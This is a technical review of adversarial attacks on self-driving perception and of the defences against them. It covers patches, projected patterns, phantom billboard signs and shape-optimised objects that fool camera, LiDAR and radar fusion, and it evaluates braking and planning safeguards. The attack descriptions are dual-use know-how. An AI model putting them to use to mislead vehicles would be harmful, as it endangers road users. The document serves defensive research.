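*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes a study that found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. When the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, part of the vehicle seemed closer than it was, enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Fences and other regular patterns can cause the same error by accident.

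The researchers also developed defences that recognise repeated patterns and tested their approach in simulation and with a real vehicle at a closed facility. The university's announcement gives no error sizes or success rates. The paper is due at a security conference in November 2026.

Comparing successive frames may not catch this error. In the example above, the stripes and the true shift grow at the same rate as the car approaches, so the false distance is always 80% of the true one. It falls smoothly from 12 metres to 8 as the true distance falls from 15 to 10. A LiDAR or radar reading would expose the mismatch immediately.

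Two other studies reached similar results in different ways. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) reports that a camouflage texture caused missed obstacles and faulty path planning in a full driving system. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), contaminating one side of a commercial stereo camera corrupted the distance estimate even though the other view was clean. A stereo camera needs both images to calculate distance, so a fault in either can make the result wrong.

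### Correcting a distance when sensors disagree

*RACF* (Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri, 2026) presents the Resilient Autonomous Car Framework, which compares sensor readings before it changes anything. It uses a depth camera, a LiDAR that scans in a single plane, and a model of how the distance should change as the car moves.

For each frame, a pretrained forecasting model called Chronos-2 predicts the distance from recent readings. A small network with 921 parameters combines this forecast with the camera's current reading, d, to calculate a corrected distance, d_c. The output is a mixture of the two:

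d_out = (1 − w)d + w·d_c

The weight w depends on r, the difference between the camera and LiDAR readings after calibration:

w = ((r − τ₁) ÷ (τ₂ − τ₁))^γ

The software limits the fraction to between 0 and 1 before applying the power γ. Suppose the thresholds τ₁ and τ₂ are 0.2 and 1.0 metres and γ is 1. If the camera measures 2.0 metres and the LiDAR 1.4, r is 0.6 and w is 0.5. With a corrected distance of 1.5 metres, the output is 1.75. If the sensors differ by less than 0.2 metres, the software leaves the camera reading unchanged.

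The LiDAR reading therefore controls how much correction the system applies, while the correction comes from the camera and the forecast. Tsai and colleagues chose this design because replacing the camera distance with one calculated from their LiDAR gave unstable results. The car's motion matters mainly during training, which penalises corrections that don't fit the car's speed.

The researchers tested the system on a QCar 2, a small research car, driving indoors at 1 to 2 metres per second. The table shows the root-mean-square error when they strongly corrupted the camera's distance data. This measure gives extra weight to large errors.

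| Method | Error under strong corruption |
|---|---|
| LiDAR alone | 0.600 |
| Chronos-2 forecast alone | 0.503 |
| Extended Kalman filter | 0.450 |
| RACF | 0.323 |

The reduction of up to 35% is relative to the forecast alone. Relative to the Kalman filter, which assumes roughly Gaussian noise, the reduction is 28%. The researchers used the camera's clean readings as the true distance, so the LiDAR's high error includes any ordinary disagreement between the two sensors.

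In a separate driving test, they placed a patch over a stop sign in the camera image for 0.5 to 3 seconds. The car stopped in time in all 30 approaches without the patch, in 5 of 30 with it, and in 24 of 30 with the patch and the correction. These totals seem inconsistent with the paper's description of ten runs per setting with two stops each, which would make 20.

The test was also favourable to RACF. The patch appeared only after the detector had found the sign reliably, so the system had good earlier readings. A printed patch would be on the sign from the start. Most of the remaining failures came from the 3-second attacks, in which the earlier readings became too old.

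Patches that covered 30% or 60% of the sign never prevented a stop. The successful patches covered at least 90%, so a blank card of the same size might have worked too.

Processing took about 49 milliseconds per frame, including the round trip to an external computer. A car at 30 mph travels about 0.7 metres in that time, so the delay is much less of a problem than with diffusion filtering.

### When one network merges the sensors

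*Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three ways to combine a camera with LiDAR. Data-level fusion adds features from one sensor to the other's input. Feature-level fusion merges the features computed from each sensor, then detects objects once. Decision-level fusion runs a separate detector for each sensor and combines the results.

A bad camera image can do far more damage if the system merges the sensor data before detection. Suppose a network averages the evidence for a pedestrian from the camera and LiDAR, and reports her if the average exceeds 0.5. Normally each sensor gives 0.9. If a patch drives the camera's value to −3, the average falls to −1.05 and the network misses the pedestrian. A separate LiDAR detector would still give 0.9.

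Cheng and colleagues attacked six fusion networks and one camera-only network with patches that changed only the camera images. They put one kind of patch on the object they wanted to hide and another on the road. The table shows each network's average score for the target object, then its mAP over the whole scene.

| Network | Target, no patch | Target, patch on it | Scene, no patch | Scene, patch on road |
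|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.655 | 0.070 | 0.758 | 0.759 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.658 | 0.110 | 0.807 | 0.808 |
| UVTR | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.734 | 0.177 | 0.724 | 0.716 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.714 | 0.219 | 0.886 | 0.553 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.712 | 0.168 | 0.824 | 0.353 |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.955 | 0.095 | 0.519 | 0.514 |

Adding LiDAR gave little protection to an object with a patch on it. The average detection score across the six fusion networks fell by 79%, to about 0.16, compared with a 90% fall for the camera-only network. Whether the car would still react to the object depends on its detection threshold.

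Patches on the road affected only the two BEVFusion networks, lowering their scores by 38% and 57%, even though BEVFusion had performed well under camera noise in Dong and colleagues' tests.

The attackers had white-box access and designed each road patch for a car standing still in one particular place. In the physical test, they photographed people with and without a printed patch on a closed road and inserted the photos into 30 frames of recorded driving data. The average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217. The LiDAR data came from the original recording, so no car's camera and LiDAR recorded the patch together.

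Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, found the same weakness with a 3D object on a vehicle's roof. They optimised its shape and colours to hide the vehicle from MMF, a fusion network, and digitally added it to the camera and LiDAR data. The table shows the share of previously detected vehicles that the detector missed on two datasets.

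| Detector | Optimised against | KITTI | XENITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | LiDAR | 31.85% | 23.80% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Nothing (random object) | 5.68% | 5.06% |
| Camera and LiDAR | LiDAR branch | 7.99% | 9.52% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Camera branch | 26.06% | 42.81% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Both branches | 32.76% | 43.15% |

Adding a camera made the detector much harder to attack through LiDAR but allowed an easier attack through the camera image. On XENITH, an attacker who could use either sensor hid more vehicles from the fusion network than from the LiDAR-only one. The counts may overstate how many vehicles went undetected, because they include any vehicle that no predicted box overlapped by more than 70%.

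The object also created false vehicles far away. To merge the data, the network matches each LiDAR point with a nearby image pixel. A rooftop 15 metres away and a wall 60 metres away can be only a few pixels apart in the image, so corrupted image features from the roof can be matched with LiDAR points on the wall. Adversarial training combined with feature denoising cut the rate of missed vehicles on XENITH from 43.15% to 3.57%, but the rate of false vehicles fell only from 11.77% to 7.53%.

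Some fusion networks fail less easily. Xie and colleagues tested DAL, which combines camera and LiDAR data. With a patch in the camera images, it scored 0.20 for cars and 0.13 for pedestrians. Both scores fell to 0.00 when the researchers also attacked the LiDAR data with a 3D object. They give no score for DAL without an attack, so the patch's effect is unclear, but 0.20 and 0.13 are close to the related camera-only network's scores on clean images.

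### Why radar may not rescue a fusion network

In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five networks that combine a camera with radar. They blurred or distorted the front camera's images, or corrupted the radar data, but didn't use optimised patches. Strong Gaussian blur lowered the mAP of the detector CRN from 0.473 to 0.353. In a separate test, removing 70% of the radar points lowered it only from 0.575 to 0.559.

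The small effect of losing radar data is also a concern. Zhou and colleagues explain that such detectors commonly use the camera to propose objects, then keep only the radar points that match those proposals. This removes many false radar points, but if a patch prevents the camera from proposing a pedestrian, the network may also discard the real radar points from that pedestrian.

The loss of camera data may also be worse than the average scores indicate. At full strength, seven of the eight camera attacks lowered the detector RADIANT's score from 0.363 to almost the same value, between 0.270 and 0.272. If the score also includes objects seen by the car's other cameras, which the researchers left unaltered, RADIANT may have lost nearly everything in the front view.

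Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating each sensor's reliability, checking whether the sensors agree, and switching to a backup when one fails. Xie and colleagues also suggest cross-checking the sensors, and combining their data at a later stage. Neither group tested whether these changes would stop the attacks.

### Objects that defeat separate detectors

Separate detectors avoid the problem of merged features, but an attacker can design an object to fool both. Cao and colleagues did this against Apollo and Autoware.AI, which run separate camera and LiDAR networks and combine their results with fixed rules. They counted an attack as successful only if both networks missed the object, so no rule for combining the results could have recovered the detection.

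They started with digital models of a traffic cone, a bench and a child's toy car, and moved points on the surface by about 3.4 centimetres on average. Changing the shape affects both the camera image and the LiDAR points. In 100 recorded scenes, both networks missed the cone and bench every time, and the toy car in at least 91% of scenes. Random Gaussian changes of similar size, applied to the cone, hid it in only 8%.

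In a simulator, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs at 30 km/h and stopped in all 100 runs with a normal cone. The altered shape made the two detectors fail together. If each had missed the cone independently 5% of the time, both would have missed it in only 0.25% of frames.

The physical evidence is weaker. A LiDAR on a real vehicle missed a 3D-printed cube in 107 of 108 frames, but the researchers lost access to the vehicle before they could test the camera too. They instead tested both sensors on a miniature road, where the networks missed a small printed cone in 18 of 20 positions. At full scale, the cone would have been about 3 to 3.5 metres from the sensors. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared could stop within that distance only from about 15 mph or less.

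The attack was also white-box. Objects designed for one combination of camera and LiDAR networks fooled other combinations about 75% of the time, but most of those combinations shared one network with the original. Median smoothing, the best of the simple filters, reduced the attack's success rate to 66% without affecting detection of normal cones, though Cao and colleagues didn't try to adapt the attack to it.

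Adding radar as a third sensor would probably make the attack harder, but Cao and colleagues warn that changing an object's shape may affect radar too. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes an object designed to fool all three sensors, with smooth metal to deflect radar, a coloured patch to fool the camera and reflective properties to interfere with LiDAR. *AdvMTO* (2026) extends the camera-LiDAR attack to detectors that use earlier frames, by keeping the object consistent across both sensors and over time.

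These objects take much more work than a printed patch, and the attacker has to leave one in the road or attach it to a vehicle. A separate LiDAR or radar detector therefore remains a useful defence against patches that hide people and vehicles, as long as the camera's output can't override it.

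## How many crashes does cautious planning prevent?

A car can often avoid a crash even when its perception is wrong, as long as it keeps enough distance, slows down or brakes in time. In simulations of OpenPilot, automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevented every crash that a false distance would have caused when it used a separate, uncorrupted sensor, but fewer than one in five when it used the corrupted distance. When errors steered the car out of its lane, even the best combination of safeguards prevented only about half of the crashes.

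### Ways to drive cautiously

A longer following distance gives the car more time to recover from a wrong reading. Slowing down also helps because it shortens the braking distance. This is why the redesigned stop-sign patches against YOLOv5 caused far fewer violations at 25 mph than at 35 mph.

Software can also block extreme commands before they reach the car. OpenPilot's safety check limits acceleration to 2 metres per second squared and braking to 3.5, according to Chen, Xiao and colleagues. A car can still crash within these limits, since three seconds at the maximum acceleration adds 6 metres per second (13 mph). The braking limit also makes emergency stops longer. From 50 mph, OpenPilot needs 71 metres to stop, compared with about 25 metres at 9.8 metres per second squared, which is close to the limit for good tyres on a dry road.

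Automatic emergency braking (AEB) and the driver are the remaining safeguards. The driver may notice the problem, respond to a warning or, in a Level 3 car, take over when prompted.

### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for how much room a self-driving car should leave. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at the company Mobileye. For a car driving behind another vehicle in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

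d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + ρa)² ÷ 2b − v_f² ÷ 2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ is the speed of the car behind and v_f that of the vehicle ahead. The formula covers a worst case in which the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes at its maximum rate, B. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond and accelerates at up to a in that time, then brakes at a rate of at least b. The first three terms add up the distance the car behind travels before it stops, and the last subtracts the distance the vehicle ahead travels.

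The safe distance for a car at 50 mph behind one at 30 mph is about 68 metres, assuming a response time of 0.5 seconds and a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. When the gap falls below this, the car must start braking within half a second and keep braking until the gap is safe again.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car following this rule never hits the vehicle ahead, provided that vehicle doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) adds a machine-checked proof of the same rule and extends the guarantee to computer code. Both proofs depend on the choice of B. A higher value covers more emergencies but requires larger gaps. If B were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and the safe distance in the example would grow to about 80 metres.

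The formula also assumes that the car knows the true gap and both speeds. If a patch makes the gap look 10 metres longer, the car in the example starts to respond at 58 metres instead of 68. It still avoids a crash if the vehicle ahead keeps its speed, because it needs only about 17 metres to slow to 30 mph. If the vehicle ahead brakes at the maximum rate, the car has 10 metres too little to stop in and hits it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing errors separately, by requiring at least two independent systems that can detect any object.

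### When automatic braking starts

In their OpenPilot simulations, Chen and colleagues used an automatic emergency braking (AEB) rule based on the time to collision. Each of the rule's time thresholds is the car's speed divided by a fixed deceleration.

| Time to collision is below | Threshold at 50 mph | Braking force |
|---|---|---|
| v ÷ 3.8 | 5.9 s | 90% |
| v ÷ 5.8 | 3.9 s | 95% |
| v ÷ 9.8 | 2.3 s | 100% |

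A car at 50 mph behind one at 30 mph closes the gap at 8.9 metres per second. If the true gap is 20 metres, the time to collision is 2.2 seconds and the car brakes fully. But if a patch adds 38 metres to the measured gap, the software calculates a time to collision of 58 ÷ 8.9 = 6.5 seconds and the car doesn't brake.

The driver may still get a warning, which sounds when the time to collision falls below

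2.5 + v ÷ a

Here 2.5 seconds is the driver's reaction time and a is how hard the driver is likely to brake. At 50 mph, if a is 5 metres per second squared, the threshold is 7.0 seconds and the warning sounds. If a is 6, the threshold is 6.2 seconds and the warning doesn't sound.

This example fits a vehicle that suddenly cuts in 20 metres ahead. On a longer approach, the simulated error was only 10 metres until the gap fell to 25 metres. A car still travelling at 50 mph would therefore start braking at a true gap of about 43 metres, even if its AEB used the corrupted distance.

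OpenPilot usually slows down before then, so a crash can also develop at a low closing speed. If the car is doing 32 mph behind a vehicle doing 30 mph, a true gap of 3 metres gives a time to collision of 3.4 seconds, which is short enough for AEB to brake. With 38 metres added to the gap, the calculated time is 46 seconds, which is too long. In the simulations, OpenPilot kept approaching the vehicle ahead, stopped detecting it at about 2 metres and accelerated into it.

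### The OpenPilot simulations

Chen and colleagues ran OpenPilot in the MetaDrive simulator. The car drove at 50 mph and approached a slower vehicle from 60 or 230 metres away, in six scenarios:

- The vehicle ahead kept to 30 mph.
- It sped up from 30 to 40 mph.
- It slowed from 40 to 30 mph.
- It braked suddenly from 30 mph to a stop.
- Another vehicle cut in from the next lane.
- The nearer of two vehicles ahead changed lanes, which revealed the other one.

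The researchers injected three kinds of fault. The first made the vehicle ahead seem 10 to 38 metres farther away, with the largest error at the shortest range. The second changed the curve of the car's planned path by 3%, as if the car had driven over a patch on the road. The third combined the first two. They ran each combination ten times, which gave 360 runs for each set of safeguards, or 120 for each kind of fault.

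The simulated driver braked 2.5 seconds after a collision warning, an unexpected acceleration or another sign of danger. If the car got too close to a lane line, the driver steered back after the same delay. When safeguards conflicted, automatic emergency braking had the highest priority and the command check the lowest.

Every run ended in a crash or a lane departure when all the safeguards were off. The table shows the share of these accidents that each set of safeguards prevented.

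| Safeguards | False distance | Steering error | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40.00% | 48.33% | 69.17% |
| Driver and command check | 45.00% | 45.83% | 38.33% |
| AEB using corrupted data | 19.17% | 40.00% | 25.83% |
| AEB with its own sensor | 100% | 40.83% | 41.67% |
| Driver, check and AEB using corrupted data | 50.83% | 47.27% | 50.00% |
| Driver, check and AEB with its own sensor | 100% | 53.33% | 51.67% |

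Each figure comes from only about 120 runs, so differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance, but the difference between 19.17% and 100% is far too large for that. AEB with its own sensor also prevented every forward collision when both faults occurred together, so all the remaining accidents in that test were lane departures.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) can't steer, but it prevented about 40% of the accidents caused by steering errors. Chen and colleagues explain that the car was accelerating towards the vehicle ahead, so AEB stopped it before it left the lane. On an empty road, AEB would not have braked.

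Another test used a neural network that took over steering and speed when its own commands differed too much from OpenPilot's. When OpenPilot received false distance data, the network cut forward collisions from 82.5% of runs to 1.67%, but lane departures rose from 17.5% to 65.83%. It prevented only 32.5% of accidents overall, even though it had clean sensor data.

### Did AEB get in the driver's way?

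Under the combined fault, a driver alone prevented 69.17% of accidents, but a driver with the command check and automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevented only about 50%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to AEB overriding the driver, because braking is less effective than steering at keeping a car in its lane.

The results don't fit this explanation well. A driver with the command check but no AEB prevented only 38.33% of crashes, so the drop occurred even without AEB, and adding AEB raised the rate. The command check may have interfered with the driver, but not under false distance, where the rate rose from 40% to 45%. Testing a driver with AEB but no command check would help separate the two effects.

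### Reaction time and icy roads

At 50 mph, a car travels 56 metres in the 2.5 seconds the simulated driver took to react. Chen and colleagues repeated the tests with drivers who reacted faster or slower, and with no other safeguards.

| Reaction time | False distance | Steering error | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 53.33% | 77.50% | 70.83% |
| 1.5 s | 55.00% | 55.83% | 70.00% |
| 2.0 s | 55.00% | 58.11% | 68.33% |
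| 2.5 s | 40.00% | 48.33% | 69.17% |
| 3.0 s | 43.33% | 52.50% | 60.83% |
| 3.5 s | 41.67% | 40.00% | 53.33% |

Fast reactions helped most against steering errors, which can quickly take a car out of its lane. They helped less against false distance, perhaps because the driver often had no reason to act until it was too late. In about a third of the false-distance runs, the simulated driver with a 2.5-second reaction time never braked.

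Slippery roads also made steering errors harder to correct. When the driver, the command check and AEB running on corrupted data were all active, halving the road's friction, roughly as heavy rain does, hardly changed the results. Cutting friction by 75%, to represent ice, lowered the prevention rate from 47.27% to 18.33% for steering errors, but only from 50.83% to 43.33% for false distance.

### How far these results apply to real patches

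Chen and colleagues simulated attacks by changing the network's output directly, using error sizes from earlier attacks, rather than by putting patches in the simulated scene. Because the attack succeeded in every run, the prevention rates don't measure the overall risk from a patch, which also depends on how often patches work. If a patch worked on one approach in ten and the safeguards prevented half of the resulting accidents, one approach in twenty would end in an accident.

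Some of the accidents would have happened without any attack. When the vehicle ahead braked suddenly to a stop, OpenPilot crashed in 10 of 20 unattacked runs, mainly on a curve. It also crashed once in each of two other scenarios, for a total of 12 accidents in 120 unattacked runs. AEB with its own sensor prevented these too, so its 100% prevention rate includes some ordinary driving failures.

That figure also depends on the sensor never failing and the brakes coming on early. At 50 mph behind a vehicle doing 30 mph, the rule applies 90% of the braking force at a gap of 53 metres. An AEB system that braked later, to avoid unnecessary braking, might not prevent every crash.

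### A stronger attack on cruise control

AEB with a clean sensor did much worse in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023). They attacked an older version of OpenPilot in CARLA by altering its camera images during the drive. Without safeguards, all 1,000 runs ended in a collision. The table compares their results with those of Chen and colleagues for false distance. Both studies also included a simulated driver and a command check.

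| AEB | Chen and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Own clean sensor | 100% | 51.3% |
| Corrupted data | 50.83% | 17.4% |
| Switched off | 45.00% | 17.4% |

In Zhou and colleagues' tests, automatic emergency braking (AEB) with a clean camera activated in every run, but often too late. They explain that the braking was delayed because the attack changed the car's motion gradually. When AEB used the same corrupted camera as the cruise control, it did not reduce crashes.

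The safeguards worked much better against cruder attacks. They prevented all 534 crashes that a weaker optimised attack would otherwise have caused, because its more visible changes to the image prompted the simulated driver to step in. A safeguard's success rate therefore depends heavily on the attack, and Chen and colleagues' fixed errors may be easier to handle than errors an attacker adapts during the drive.

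Zhou and colleagues also tried the attack on a real Lexus fitted with OpenPilot. The car approached a full-size model vehicle made of plastic pipe, with a photograph on the back, pulled by two small robots. With its cruising speed set to 28 mph, the Lexus followed the model safely when there was no attack, but under attack it hit the model even though its emergency braking had activated.

The warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before the collision, less than the 2.5 seconds an average driver needs to react. This shows that the attack can work on a real car, but software inside the system supplied the altered images, so a printed patch may not have the same effect.

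### Slowing down when the lane is unclear

The safeguards in the OpenPilot simulations mostly acted after the car had started to behave dangerously. A planner could act sooner if the network's confidence fell before the car left its path. *WIP*, a short 2021 paper by Liang, Jiao and colleagues, reports such a fall in an earlier version of OpenPilot. As the simulated car approached a patch on the road, the network's confidence in both lane lines dropped sharply before the car began to drift, eventually by more than a metre.

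OpenPilot already used its confidence in the lane lines, but in a way that made the attack worse. It steered along a weighted average of the two lane lines and a path that the network predicted separately. When confidence in the lines fell, the average gave more weight to the predicted path, which the patch had bent towards the next lane.

Jiao, Liang and colleagues, in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, also from 2021, changed how the car responded to low confidence. They ran the network 20 times per image with a random fifth of certain connections switched off, and measured how much the results varied. They added this to the network's own estimate of the noise in its data:

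σ² = σ²(model) + σ²(data)

The planner then moved each lane line inwards by σ. If the lines are 1.8 metres to either side of the car and σ is 0.3 metres, the usable lane narrows from 3.6 to 3 metres. Uncertainty grows with distance, so the two lines eventually meet and leave a triangle of road that the car can treat as safe. The planner also gave more weight to the less uncertain line, reused the most confident result from the last 0.35 seconds, and braked while confidence stayed low.

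In a simulator, a car travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) with the original OpenPilot drifted 0.8 to 1.2 metres, enough to leave its lane. With the new planner, it drifted 0.1 to 0.4 metres and stayed in the lane. The planner reduced the drift by 55.34% to 90.76% across 12 combinations of patch position and design.

In a separate test on recorded motorway images, the method reduced the largest drift by about 66.8%. The car's speed was fixed, so the improvement must have come from better steering rather than braking.

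These results depend on the patch lowering the network's confidence. Jiao and colleagues used an existing attack that wasn't optimised to keep confidence high, but an adaptive attacker could add that goal. The tests also covered only straight roads at one speed. In the newer OpenPilot that Chen and colleagues tested, the attack targets a curve predicted by the network, so a method based on lane lines might need changes to work there.

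### Small errors at the wrong moment

Perception errors that look harmless can also make a planner crash the car. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for such errors in five CARLA scenarios with two planners. They first hid another vehicle from the planner just long enough to cause a collision. They then replaced as many of the missed detections as possible with small errors in position or direction, keeping each change only if the car still crashed.

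In a left turn across traffic, one missed detection among almost 400, together with an average position error of about 0.1 metres, was enough to cause a crash. Most of the errors found scored better on standard detection measures than 99% of a real detector's results on recorded drives. A good average detection score therefore doesn't guarantee safe driving, just as the average miss rate didn't predict which cars would run a stop sign.

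Following another vehicle in a lane was harder to disrupt. The planner crashed only after the search had hidden the vehicle in at least 63 of 473 detections, with an average position error of 0.55 metres in the rest. A car that only has to match the speed of the vehicle ahead has more chances to correct a mistake than one crossing traffic.

These dangerous combinations seem to be rare. Before the search, Sadeghi and colleagues adjusted the system until it had no collisions in 100 random samples of typical detector errors per scenario. When they added random changes to the dangerous errors, most of the crashes soon disappeared. Ordinary noise is therefore unlikely to produce the exact sequence of errors needed for a crash, and an attacker using a printed patch would struggle to control a vehicle's apparent position to within centimetres in every frame. The other vehicles also followed fixed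 paths, whereas real drivers might have braked or swerved.

### Planners that allow for uncertainty

A planner can allow for position errors by estimating how likely a collision is, instead of treating every position as exact. Xu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, did this for junctions without traffic lights. Their software estimates whether another vehicle will turn left, turn right or go straight on, then predicts its path and how uncertain that path is. The probability of a collision is

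P = 1 − Φ(d ÷ σ)

Here d is the predicted gap between the vehicles at their closest point, σ is the combined uncertainty in both positions, and Φ is the share of the bell curve below a given number of standard deviations. If P is above 1%, the car plans to stop before it reaches the other vehicle's path.

With a gap of 4 metres and an uncertainty of 1 metre, P is 0.003% and the car continues. If the uncertainty doubles to 2 metres, P rises to 2.3% and the car gives way. More noise in the position estimates therefore makes the car more cautious, without a separate rule for bad sensor data.

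The planner built by Xu and colleagues had no collisions in simulated trials. A planner that treated its predictions as certain crashed in 36% of trials, and one that built the collision probability directly into its path calculation crashed in 10%. Planners of this last type can fail to find any permitted path when uncertainty is high, because the clearance they need can be wider than the road. Xu and colleagues avoid this by marking out a safe area first, then planning a path inside it. They also ran their planner on small wheeled robots.

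None of these trials included an attack, and a patch could make the calculation wrong by changing the estimated gap, d, without changing its uncertainty, σ. If the true gap is 2 metres and σ is 2 metres, P is 16% and the car should stop. If a patch raises the estimated gap to 40 metres, P falls to almost zero. The certified controller that slows the car when road grip is uncertain avoids this problem only for attacks within its size limit.

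Even without an attack, the planner needs an accurate estimate of its uncertainty. Suppose it keeps out of a circle that should contain another vehicle's centre 95% of the time. If the software estimates σ at 1 metre in each direction, the circle has a radius of 2.45 metres. If σ is really 2 metres, the same circle contains the vehicle's centre only 53% of the time.

Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, studied this problem in closed-loop tests on nuPlan, a driving benchmark. They gave the same planner predictions from two similar networks, only one of which could use the detector's uncertainty about an object's class, such as car or pedestrian. The planner drove better in complex scenarios with that network's predictions. In one example, the car kept smoothly to its lane with the better-calibrated predictions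 but swerved aggressively with the others.

It is less clear that the extra information caused the improvement. Shah and colleagues note that nuPlan doesn't include uncertainty about object types, so the network couldn't use its main advantage in the prediction tests on that dataset.

*Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) reports a collision rate of 0.96% when the planner accounts for uncertainty in predictions of other vehicles' movements, compared with 3.71% for the best earlier method tested. However, the test was open-loop, so small planning errors couldn't build up over time as they could on a road.

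Most of these planners drive more cautiously whenever uncertainty rises, even if the uncertainty doesn't affect what the car should do. For example, the perception system may be unable to classify a parked vehicle as a van or a small lorry, but the car has to pass at the same distance either way. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) proposes simulating the possible outcomes first, so that the car tries to resolve an uncertainty only when the answer could change its decision.

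## What does caution cost, and can an attacker exploit it?

A cautious car sometimes brakes unnecessarily, and an attacker can trigger this. Researchers have stopped a Tesla by showing a stop sign on a billboard for an eighth of a second, and have stopped a simulated car permanently by placing cardboard boxes beside the road. Lorries have also braked for no visible reason on public roads, but no source links those cases to a patch or any other attack.

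### Where to set the braking threshold

Suppose the software estimates a probability p that an obstacle ahead is real. Let F be the harm from braking for nothing and M the harm from failing to brake for a real obstacle. Braking does less harm on average when

pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F ÷ (F + M)

If M is 100 times F, the car should brake whenever p is above 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. A car with sensible settings will therefore make many emergency stops that turn out to be unnecessary. If a heavy lorry is close behind and a needless stop is a tenth as harmful as a missed obstacle, the threshold rises to about 9%.

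A low threshold also helps an attacker who wants to stop the car. An attack that creates a false pedestrian only has to raise p from nearly zero to just above 1%, while one that hides a real pedestrian has to push p from nearly 100% to below 1%. This adds to the advantage that appearing attacks already have when one brief success is enough.

### A small error rate across a fleet

Real emergencies are rare, so even a very low rate of false alarms can produce more false stops than necessary ones. If an invented fleet of one million cars each drove 15,000 km a year, and drivers failed to brake for a real hazard once every million kilometres, there would be 15,000 emergencies a year. The table compares two invented settings for AEB.

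| Yearly result | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of emergencies caught | 80% | 95% |
| Emergencies caught | 12,000 | 14,250 |
| Distance between false stops | 500,000 km | 50,000 km |
| False stops | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| Share of stops that were necessary | 29% | 4.5% |

With the lower threshold, each driver has a false stop about once every three years, but the fleet has more than 800 a day. Each additional emergency caught comes with 120 additional false stops. If one false stop in 1,000 causes a collision, the lower threshold is clearly better, because it catches 2,250 more emergencies and causes 270 new collisions. If one in 100 does, the lower threshold causes 2,700 new collisions and is probably worse.

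A rate of one false stop per 50,000 km is also very hard to achieve. At an average of 50 km/h and 20 frames per second, the camera records 72 million frames over that distance. If a single frame were enough to trigger the brakes, a detector that reported a false obstacle in one frame per million would stop the car about every 700 km.

The benefits of real automatic emergency braking (AEB) systems are large enough to justify some false stops. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), made AEB mandatory for new light vehicles in a 2024 rule that has not yet taken full effect. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) estimates that the rule will save at least 362 lives a year and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries. It also cites an insurance institute's estimate that AEB halves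 crashes in which a car hits the vehicle ahead.

### Phantom signs and pedestrians

A phantom is an image of an object, projected onto a surface or shown on a screen, that a car treats as real. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) tested phantoms on a Tesla Model X with two generations of hardware and on the Mobileye 630, an advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS). When a stop sign appeared for 125 milliseconds in an advertisement on a digital billboard, Tesla's Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. Autopilot also braked for a pedestrian projected onto the road. The Mobileye device gave false notifications in response to phantom road signs.

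Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020), a news digest, gives a longer time for the Tesla. It reports that an image had to appear for 0.42 seconds to fool the car reliably, and an eighth of a second to fool the Mobileye. Both accounts could be right if an image shown for the shorter time stopped the Tesla only sometimes.

Software could ignore such brief images by waiting for more frames. At 20 frames per second, a 125-millisecond image appears in at most three frames, so a tracker that needs four detections in a row, like Apollo's, would never list it. Waiting half a second would rule out the 0.42-second image too. But a car at 30 mph travels 6.7 metres in half a second, nearly half the 15 metres it needs to stop.

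The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which would have detected nothing where the projected pedestrian stood. Nassi and colleagues couldn't inspect Tesla's software, but they believe it probably followed a "better safe than sorry" policy, in which the camera's detection was enough even if no other sensor confirmed it. This policy would be reasonable against attacks that hide real objects, but it would also allow phantom attacks to work.

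Their proposed defence, GhostBusters, needs only the camera. Four small neural networks check whether an object's reflected light, surroundings, surface and depth look real, and the software combines their results. GhostBusters identified 99.4% of phantoms with no false positives. As with Sahu and colleagues' perfect score, this result doesn't rule out frequent false alarms on real roads. If the filter rejected a real pedestrian, the car might not brake.

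Later work removed the need for a screen or projector. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes hiding a road sign in a printed advertisement, such as one on the back of a bus, so that the attacker doesn't have to be present or hack anything near the road. In the test, a Mobileye 630 PRO interpreted the advertisement as a real traffic sign. The paper also shows that a Tesla can make this kind of mistake without an attacker. One identified a Burger King sign as a stop sign, and another identified the moon as a yellow traffic light.

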